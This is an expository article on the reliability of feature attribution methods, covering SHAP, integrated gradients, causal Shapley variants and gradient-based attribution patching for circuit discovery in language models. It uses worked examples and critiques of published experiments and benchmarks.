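Take f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₁x₂ at (2, 4) again, with a baseline of (0, 0). If x₁ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 6, and x₂ then adds 8. If x₂ comes first, it adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 14. The Shapley values are therefore 10 and 4, and integrated gradients gives the same numbers. The two methods disagree on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with the same baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is smaller along the whole path, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Interventions support both answers, since lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 changes nothing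 but lowering it to 0 removes the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) minus the baseline output, or minus the average output if the baseline is a distribution. Linearity, in the form used below, means that if the model is a sum of one-variable functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

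Completeness requires the scores to account for the entire change in output from the baseline x′, so if a model has only one input, that input's score must be f(x) − f(x′). For example, f(x) = x² − x has slope 2x − 1 = +1 at x = 1, so a small increase in x raises the output. But f(1) and f(0) are both 0, so every complete method gives x a score of 0 against a baseline of 0. Against a baseline of −1, where f = 2, the score is −2. A user who takes the score of 0 to mean that x doesn't matter, or the score of −2 to mean that raising x lowers the output, is wrong about what happens near x = 1.

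The scores are correct. Setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the output at 1 is two units lower than the output at −1. But the scores measure the effects of a large intervention that ends at the baseline, so it is a mistake to use them to predict the effect of a small one.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this mistake can be as bad as ignoring the model. In their theorem, a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value and the others stay fixed. The first hypothesis is that the response follows a curve g₀, such as a rising line, and the second is that it follows g₁, such as a falling line. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies some rule that turns them into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis.

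Bilodeau and colleagues measure the rule by its worst case. Its specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the first hypothesis, over all models that follow g₀ near the input. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting that hypothesis, over all models that follow g₁ there. Rejecting with probability τ regardless of the scores gives a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which sum to 1. The theorem states that no rule using a complete and linear method can exceed that sum, which is the sense in which such a rule is "no better than random guessing".

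The theorem assumes that the baseline has some probability outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. An all-zero baseline or the training data will usually meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow g₀ or g₁ near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks can represent such functions. Linear models cannot, and for them the scores do reveal the model's behaviour.

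The idea of the proof is to leave the model alone near the input and change it far away. Suppose there is one feature, with x = 1, a baseline of 0 and δ = 0.2. Here are two models, each made of straight lines between the listed points:

| x | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Around x = 1, model A rises and model B falls, but both have a score of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. By choosing a different value at x = 0, we could give both models any other score without changing either model between 0.8 and 1.2. If a rule rejects "rising" with probability c when the score is 0.5, it is right about model A with probability 1 − c and about model B with probability c. By linearity, the argument extends to many features, since the models can be sums of one-variable functions. The same method can also produce models that behave identically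 near the input but have different scores.

Shrinking the neighbourhood does not help, because the baseline stays fixed. A plain gradient has no baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can perfectly distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one if the neighbourhood is small enough.

The theorem shows that a score that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, cannot be used to answer a question about local behaviour without further knowledge of the model. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different kind of result.

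Bilodeau and colleagues discuss an analysis of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how well patients survived. This inference can fail even if each criterion is simply applied or not, a case the theorem doesn't strictly cover because it assumes features with more than a few possible values. Suppose applying either of two criteria alone raises the result by 1, and applying both changes nothing. Each criterion adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so both Shapley values are zero.

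### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how well the scores work for trained networks. Nobody trains model B on purpose, and training might favour functions for which the scores are a good guide.

The worst case is worth taking seriously partly because the counterexamples are so simple. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that the result holds when the models' steepness is limited, so requiring a smooth model does not make the inference reliable. The sign of the score is often wrong even for ordinary members of a simple family of functions. As an average case, they consider f(x) = axⁿ − x, with n ≥ 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the slope is positive when a > 1/n. If the baseline values of x average 0 and those of xⁿ average m, the score is a(1 − m) − 1, which for m < 1 is positive only when a > 1/(1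 − m). For m between ½ and 1, the slope is therefore positive and the score negative whenever a is between ½ and 2, which has a probability of about 29%.

The direct evidence comes from experiments on eight standard datasets. Five are tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone), and three contain small images (handwritten digits, clothing and the ten object classes of CIFAR-10). Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starting points and took 20 test examples. To see what each network did, they moved one feature through 20 values within 10% of its range, kept the others fixed and recorded the output. For images, they sampled ten pixels.

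Shapley values and integrated gradients were tested on two tasks. Algorithmic recourse means working out whether someone should raise or lower a feature to increase the model's output, for example to get a loan. The test was whether a higher score for a feature went with a larger average output above the feature's current value than below it. Spurious-feature identification means checking whether the output is sensitive to a feature that should not matter, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The test was whether the size of the score identified features to which the output was unusually sensitive.

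SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on almost all of these tests. Integrated gradients generally worked better with each feature's minimum value as the baseline than with zero, but a user could not have known this in advance from the data. On some of the tables, plain gradients did much better than chance. So did SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs around the input. On images, every method was near chance.

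The results on tables are more informative than those on images. A single pixel barely affects an image classifier, and when Bilodeau and colleagues moved features by less than 1% of their range, the recorded output sometimes did not change. Some of the failure on images may therefore have occurred because there was little to detect. The networks were also small by present standards. Still, they were ordinary trained networks, and training did not make SHAP or integrated gradients reliable for these tasks. Gradients did better on tables, perhaps because those networks were close to linear over short distances, as Bilodeau and colleagues suggest.

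The proposed remedy is to query the model directly instead of using the attribution score. To test whether a feature matters within some range, one samples values in that range, runs the model on each, and checks whether the output changes. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, n evaluations detect a change of size ε within a distance δ with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, and the test never produces a false positive. Suppose L = 1 and the question is whether a 5% change in the input can move the output by more than 1%. For a single feature, five evaluations give a detection rate above 90%. For ten features changed jointly, such as the pixels of a watermark, the same rate takes about 20,000 evaluations, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of features.

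This is the same advice as for the horse classifier, where editing the copyright tag confirmed that the classifier relied on it, which the heatmap had only suggested. An attribution method can still save work by narrowing down which features to edit. But when the question is about one known feature and anyone can run the model, the attribution score seems to add little.

### When features are correlated

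Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of their kind with completeness and two other properties. But they are unique only for a given choice of v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present, and there are two natural ways to define that output.

The conditional definition, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], averages the output over the cases in the data that share the known values. The interventional definition, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], sets the features in S to their known values and draws the others from their usual joint distribution, whether or not the combination ever occurs. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula, but because it is hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional one, assuming that the features are independent. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers only the interventional version, though they expect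 a similar result for the conditional one.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and data in which x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. Both are 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the input is (1, 1).

| Features present | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
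| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, learning x₂ reveals x₁, so either feature adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Each feature therefore gets 0.25. In the interventional version, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is correct. They distinguish a feature of a person or object from the number entered into the algorithm. The entered numbers cause the output, and intervening on some of them leaves the rest with their usual distribution. The interventional formula computes the result of such an intervention, which requires no knowledge of how the features affect each other in the world. On this view, the quantity that Lundberg and Lee treated as a convenient approximation is the correct one. The argument seems right for anyone who wants to know what the model computes, because changing the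 copy x₂ alone would never change the output, just as with the unused unit h2 in the earlier two-unit network.

The numerical evidence from Janzing and colleagues is weaker than the argument. They fitted linear models to smartphone motion data and compared both kinds of Shapley value with each feature's true contribution, which they took to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. For a linear model, this is the formula for the interventional value, so the comparison was almost bound to favor that value.

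The argument for conditional values is that interventional values depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur, here (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is harmless for f = x₁. But the model 4x₁ − 3x₂ gives the same output as x₁ on both inputs that do occur, and its interventional values at (1, 1) are 2 and −1.5, while its conditional values are still 0.25 and 0.25. If a network has never seen inputs like (1, 0), its behaviour there may be an accident of training, and someone who cares only about realistic inputs has no reason to want a score that depends on it. The interventional values are still true of the model, because 4x₁ − 3x₂ does respond to x₂, and an attacker or a faulty sensor that changed only the reported value of x₂ would change the output.

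Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version of the Shapley value suits a different purpose. To illustrate the use of interventional values, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by one kind of Shapley value or the other, replaced up to ten features in that order with their average values, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking. For a model that is linear in the log odds, the interventional value is exactly the change that this replacement produces, so the result again follows almost by definition. It does show that interventional values can reliably tell an applicant how the model's prediction would have differed if a given entry had been average.

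For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. If it keeps the wrong one, interventional values give the true cause no credit, because the model does not use it. Conditional values spread the credit over the group, and ranking by them recovered more of the 40 genes. They are therefore useful for choosing genes to test in the laboratory, but they do not identify the causes, since a gene that is only correlated with a true cause also gets credit. Chen and colleagues got much the same benefit with interventional values by fitting an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional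 values took six hours.

A third example shows how far conditional values can be from a causal claim about the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received a share of the credit. The model did not take body mass index as an input, so nobody could test this score by changing its value and rerunning the model. Such a score might still help an auditor notice that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers left out, though an ordinary correlation analysis would also reveal this.

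Conditional values also depend on having enough data to estimate the averages, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that they are highly sensitive to sparse data. If only one person in the dataset has a certain exact income, conditioning on that income fixes all the other features at that person's values.

Neither version makes a ranking stable when features are nearly interchangeable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a formal check in the proof language Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to the individual model, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here describes the ranking, not whether the scores add up.) If two features are near copies, equally accurate models may rely mainly on either one. Retraining can switch which one the model relies on, and a faithful ranking then has to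 change too. This doesn't undermine a claim about one deployed model, but a claim about which features the data made important needs evidence from more than one model.

### SHAP scores for features inside a language model

Researchers have also begun to use SHAP on internal features, where they can again compare the scores with the results of direct edits. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations at layer 7 into 32,768 features. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They then computed SHAP scores for the features' contributions to the probes' outputs.

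Each edit to the language model itself increased one feature at the last token of a sentence. The measured effect was the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" as the next word. The test covered 116 features that were active reasonably often and had nonzero weight in the linear probe.

The sizes of the SHAP scores had a modest rank correlation with the sizes of the effects, 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the network. Both correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The correlation between signed scores and signed effects was much weaker, at −0.05 for the linear probe and −0.16 for the network, neither distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's raw weights, which require no extra computation, predicted the direction of the effects better, with a correlation of 0.41. In further tests on random samples of 20 features, no association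 remained significant after correction.

SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method, all applied to the network probe, agreed with each other more closely (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them agreed with the edits. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no evidence that they have found causes. Their conclusion follows because methods that start from the same probe and similar baselines can share errors.

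Xie and Al-Moubayed removed features one at a time in 100 sentences and considered only the active ones. Scores computed for the individual sentence were slightly better than chance at predicting the direction of the effect. Scores averaged over many sentences tended to predict the wrong direction, with correlations of −0.31 and −0.44 for the two probes, but they were better at predicting the size of the effect, clearly so for the network probe. A feature that usually matters may push in different directions in different sentences.

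In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the sentiment of 100 sentences in a known way and checked whether the scores identified the features whose activity had changed. The probability that a changed feature outranked an unchanged one was 0.79 when a clause with a clear sentiment was added, but 0.52 when the only sentiment word was deleted, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Deletions may also score poorly because a feature specific to the deleted word is inactive in the new sentence and so gets little credit, even though its absence changed the output. An absence can be a cause on the interventionist account, but these scores mostly miss causes of this kind.

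These results test the whole chain of inference from a score to a probe to a model, rather than SHAP alone. The SHAP scores describe the probe, while the edits test the language model. If a probe relies on information that the model carries but does not use, the scores can be right about the probe and still fail to predict the effect of any edit. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, because people who interpret a probe usually want to learn about the underlying model. Finding out how much of the failure is due to SHAP would require computing the scores for the "wonderful" and "awful" logits themselves. That measure is also rough, as it moved in the expected direction in only 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions.

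### Attributing effects in the world

The methods so far leave out how a real change in one feature, such as a loan applicant's income, would affect the others. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues (2020) try to include these effects by defining v(S) in terms of an intervention on the features in the world, whose effects reach the other inputs before the model is run.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that income x₁ fully determines savings x₂, so that savings is a copy of income. If the model uses only income, the causal Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0.5 for income and 0 for savings, since changing savings does not change income. If the model uses only savings, both get 0.25, because raising income raises savings too. Interventional values give all the credit to savings in the second case, and conditional values are 0.25 each in both cases. The causal values differ between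 the two cases only because someone has specified the causal direction between income and savings.

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by intervening on single arrows of such a graph, so that a feature's direct influence on the prediction can vary separately from the influence it passes on through other features. The method still explains the model's prediction, so if the model is wrong about who defaults, a perfect account of how income affects its output is also wrong about default.

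Two other methods from 2026 attribute the outcome itself. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, define v(S) as the expected real outcome for a given kind of person if someone takes the actions in S, a subset of a list of possible actions. Shapley's formula, unchanged, then divides the joint effect of all the actions among them. The causal content comes entirely from the estimates of v(S), which require well-defined actions and no unmeasured factor that affects both who receives them and the outcome. In simulations with three interacting actions and known effects, the average error in the shares was 0.107, compared with 0.173 when each action was assessed alone. Without interactions, the advantage disappeared, as expected.

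Georgiades and Varnava used real data to study a related question, what predicts how strongly a treatment affects someone. In a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th in importance for predicting how long someone stayed unemployed, but second for predicting the effect of the bonus. This does not mean that acquiring a dependent would change the effect. The ranking comes from applying SHAP to a fitted model of the effect, so errors in that model also affect the ranking. Over five reruns with different random splits of the data, the estimated effect for one typical person averaged −0.155 on the logarithm of unemployment duration, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

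Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, try to estimate the effect of every feature at once, without a list of actions or a causal graph. For each feature, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the target is

Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)],

divided by the standard deviation of the outcome Y. They generated a large number of artificial datasets from structural causal models, for which they could compute these effects, and trained a transformer to predict them from the table of observations alone.

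Two small examples show why SHAP scores can differ from causal effects. If X₁ affects Y only through X₂, X₁ adds little to a prediction that already uses X₂, so SHAP gives X₁ a low score even though changing it would have a large effect on Y. If Y causes X₁, as a disease causes a symptom, X₁ predicts Y very well and gets a high score, but changing it would not change Y.

On new artificial datasets from the same families, the correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.95 for linear systems and 0.74 for linear systems with hidden common causes. Predictions based on simple correlation with Y reached about 0.6 in both. Real data may not resemble any of these families. More data would not always help, because two causal models can generate exactly the same observations but differ in their effects, like the two equation systems for X, Y and Z in the first section. Flaxman and colleagues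 prove that in such cases their method tends towards an average of the different answers, weighted by how common each kind of system was in the artificial training data.

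## Gradient estimates of what patching would show

Xie and Al-Moubayed could compare SHAP scores with direct edits because they tested only 116 features. Activation patching requires a separate run of the model for every component it tests, and a large language model has far too many components for that. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token position. Patching all of them for just one pair of prompts would take a month at a thousand runs per second.

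The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches. Unlike most attribution scores, these estimates approximate the effect of a specific intervention, so researchers can measure their error.

### The straight-line estimate

Let M(a) be the output measure, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", as a function of one component's activation a. If the component's activation on the other prompt is a + δ, patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). Taylor's theorem expands this difference as

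M(a + δ) − M(a) = M′(a)δ + ½M″(a)δ² + …

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, M′(a)δ. For a vector of activations, this is the dot product of the gradient with δ. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the activations of every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. These three passes are enough to estimate the effect of patching each component in the model.

The estimate is exact if M is a straight line between the two activations. Otherwise it can be far off. For the earlier function min(a, 1), the gradient at 3 is zero, so a patch from 3 to 0 has an estimated effect of 0 and a true effect of −1. For a patch from 0 to 3, the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimated effect is 3 and the true effect is 1.

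For M(a) = a² and a patch from 1 to 3, the gradient is 2 and δ is 2, so the estimate is 4. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. Since M″ = 2, the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which is exactly the difference. This term would not help with min(a, 1), whose second derivative at 3 is also zero. That function is flat around a = 3 and starts to fall only once a drops below 1, so a better estimate has to use the gradient at another point between the original and patched values.

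### Finding circuits with edge scores

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is hypothesized to carry out a task. To find one, researchers need to score the connections, or edges, as well as the components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the gradient estimate to edges and kept those with the largest scores, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP). They tested it on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already found. The best known is indirect object identification (IOI), where a model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other two were completing the documentation of a Python function and naming a year later than a given one.

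On two of the three tasks, EAP recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges exactly and discards those with little effect. On the third, one version of ACDC did better. EAP's estimates were inaccurate even so. On the documentation task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues infer that the estimates were about twice too large. This inference is doubtful, because an ordinary regression slope equals the correlation, here √0.27 ≈ 0.52, times the ratio of the true effects' spread to the estimated effects' spread. The two spreads must therefore have been nearly the same, and the low slope mostly reflects the weak correlation. EAP did overestimate the effects of a few outlying edges, because the measure rose and then levelled off, as min(a, 1) does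 between 0 and 3.

Poor estimates of effect size can still rank the right edges near the top, which is all that circuit recovery requires. Syed and colleagues point out that the known circuits are also imperfect standards, since people found them by hand. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

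Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested circuits by intervention instead of comparing them with earlier ones. They replaced the activation on every edge outside the circuit with its value from the other prompt. A circuit is faithful if the model then performs as before. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, EAP's circuits failed this test completely until they included 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the input to the first MLP layer too low, although the task depends on that edge.

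Their improved method, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients and averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. For min(a, 1) and a patch from 3 to 0, five such points are 3, 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6. The gradient is 0 at the first four and 1 at the last, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. With more points, the estimate approaches the true −1. Averaging also lets researchers measure a patch's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Plain EAP would give every edge a score of 0 on this measure, because without a patch the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where every gradient is zero.

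EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried. On the task of naming a given capital's country, EAP-IG's circuits recovered at least 20 percentage points more of the model's performance. On IOI, however, circuits based on exact patching soon recovered over 80%, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% when they used the difference in logits.

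EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the true effects than EAP's did, with correlations above 0.8 on every task. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and it ranked the edges better only near the top of the list. One reason may be that EAP-IG blends the two whole inputs, which changes all activations together, whereas the patch it is meant to estimate changes a single edge.

### Saturated attention and cancelling routes

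Kramár and colleagues studied which components attribution patching misses in Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters. Many were the queries and keys of attention heads. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If one weight is close to 1, small changes to the scores hardly affect it, so the gradient is almost zero.

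Suppose a head can attend to two tokens with scores of 10 and 0, giving the first a weight of 0.99995. If a patch lowers the first token's score to −2, that token's weight falls to 0.12. The gradient estimate of this fall is only about 0.0005. Kramár and colleagues correct this error by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two ordinary forward passes.

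They trace other misses to components whose direct and indirect effects on the output have opposite signs. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. An estimate of −9.9 for the indirect effect is off by only 10%, but it reduces the estimated total to 0.1. To find such components, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. AtP* combines this with the attention fix. Blocking gradients helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the direct and indirect effects rarely cancel on all of them.

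The experiments compared how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by patching. Attribution patching beat every alternative, including patching components in groups, and AtP* found some important components that attribution patching had missed. Attribution patching worked only somewhat less well on two unrelated texts than on carefully matched prompts. Kramár and colleagues assessed how well the methods ranked the components, but not how close the estimated effects were to the true ones.

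### Correcting the estimate

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors and added the second-order term. For a vector of activations this term is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. H is too large to compute in full, but one more backward pass gives the product Hδ. When the patch is too large for a single correction to be accurate, they divide it into several equal steps and correct each one.

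The next table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column shows the error when integrated gradients is applied to each head separately, which Zhang and Wang thought required too much computation for the largest models.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
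|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

The correction works well on IOI in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, the patches move the activations so far that a single correction step makes the estimates much worse. The correction helps little on factual prompts. In theory, taking more steps should bring both the multi-step correction and integrated gradients as close to the exact effect as one likes. But on Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35, so the remaining error must have some other source. The same may be true for the factual prompts.

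Zhang and Wang conclude that the main source of error is the response of the downstream network, not the nonlinearity of the patched component. This has to be true of the attention outputs they patched, because those enter the residual stream through a linear map and everything nonlinear comes later. For neurons, however, most of the error seems to arise in the neuron's own activation function. In their Pythia-410M results, the median error was 35% for patches to a neuron's input and 4% for patches to its output, although the true effect is the same in both cases because the input determines the output.

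They argue against this explanation by comparing the curvature of the activation function, f″(z), with the curvature of the whole network and finding almost no correlation (0.04). But by the chain rule, f″(z) is multiplied by the gradient at the neuron's output before it contributes to the network's curvature, and that gradient differs from neuron to neuron. We should therefore expect a weak correlation with f″(z) alone even if the local nonlinearity matters a great deal. Their results also don't contradict the diagnosis of saturated attention, because that diagnosis concerned queries and keys, and they patched the outputs of heads.

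Curvature from any source can be a sign that a gradient estimate is wrong. The reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. For a² and a patch from 1 to 3, the score is 4/4 = 1, which correctly indicates an error as large as the estimate. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, flagging every score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all the components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

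Underestimating a head's effect can leave an important head out of a circuit. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest effect on IOI among 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, outside a 20-head circuit. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The top 20 heads in the corrected ranking were the 20 with the largest true effects, while the original top 20 included 19 of them. The five-step correction also raised the share of the top five heads found from 70% to 83% on the task of naming a later year.

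*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) corrects the estimates with real patches instead of second derivatives. On a given prompt, the estimates for many components have errors of the same sign. The method patches a small sample of neurons from across the range of estimates, finds the median error and adds it to the estimates for the unpatched neurons. It uses its remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

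With 256 patches for each layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because the results got worse in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues adjusted the other estimates using the errors of the neurons with the largest estimates. Nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects were found with or without the correction, so it mainly improved the estimates for the other neurons.

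Errors also tend to recur across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues learned corrections on some factual prompts, and these reduced the error in the attention heads' average effects on new factual prompts by 75 to 79%. But on IOI, a correction learned the same way increased the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. A correction validated on one task therefore needs new checks before it is used on another.

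### The MIB benchmark

Papers have used different models, tasks and measures, which makes their methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with fixed pairs of prompts and a private test set. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit.

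The first of its two tracks tests methods for finding circuits. Let m be the difference in logits between two answers. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit gives the same difference as the full model. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and the benchmark computes two areas from the curve of f against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5, better than the 1 of a perfect copy of the model, but CMD would be 0.5 instead of 0.

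Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods on this track were attribution methods and mask optimisation, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. Zhang and Wang later tested their five-step correction on six of the benchmark's model-task combinations, and it beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of them. On IOI in GPT-2, for example, CPR was 1.19 for EAP, 1.83 for EAP-IG and 2.24 for the correction. Averaged over all sizes, the corrected method's circuits had more than twice the full model's logit difference, because they left out components that work against the correct answer. CPR is therefore useful for finding what promotes an answer, but CMD is the more suitable measure for describing how the model arrives at it. CMD was 0.035 for EAP, 0.032 for EAP-IG and 0.025 for the correction.

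The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can find the part of an activation vector that represents a given variable in a proposed algorithm, such as the digit carried in an addition. The test replaces that part with its value from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to replace by training on such interventions. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons. A gradient estimate for a sparse autoencoder feature may therefore be accurate even if the feature matches a variable in the model's algorithm no better than a neuron does.

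A high rank on the first track shows that gradient scores are good at choosing edges, but not that they can replace interventions, because the benchmark uses interventions to evaluate the chosen edges.

### Scores built for one intervention

Comparing scores with interventions on every connection requires a small network. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) used a model of the fruit fly's visual system, wired according to a map of the real neurons and trained to estimate motion in films. The model has 604 adjustable connection strengths, each shared by all the connections from one type of cell to another. Dhawan intervened on each strength in ten trained versions of the network and measured two responses to moving stripes.

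The three main interventions were setting a connection's signal to zero, replacing it with its average over other films, and replacing it with its signal from the other test. A gradient estimate has to be computed for a particular intervention. Suppose connection A carries a signal of 10 now and 9.9 on average, connection B carries 2 now and 0 on average, and the output has a gradient of 1 with respect to both. Zeroing lowers the output by 10 for A and 2 for B, while averaging lowers it by 0.1 for A and 2 for B. The two interventions therefore rank the connections in opposite orders, and each ranking is correct for its own intervention.

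The table compares EAP scores with the measured effects. The correlations are rank correlations over all 604 connections, one for each response.

| Score built for | Intervention measured | Correlations | Share of the true top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Zeroing | 0.90, 0.89 | 50% |
| Zeroing | Average | 0.19, 0.06 | 49% |
| Average | Average | 0.88, 0.86 | 66% |
| Zeroing | Other test | 0.28, −0.03 | 48% |
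| Other test | Other test | 0.81, 0.76 | 57% |

The scores predicted the order of the effects well when they were built for the intervention being tested, but hardly at all when they were built for a different one. This mismatch mattered much less for identifying the most important connections, though even the best scores found only about 13 of the top 20.

Integrated gradients did worse than the plain gradient estimate here. With averages as the replacement, its correlations were 0.57 and 0.39, even when Dhawan matched it to the intervention. It averages gradients along a path that changes all 604 connections together, whereas each measured effect comes from changing one. EAP-IG has the same mismatch, so averaging over more points improves the estimate only if the path is close enough to the intervention.

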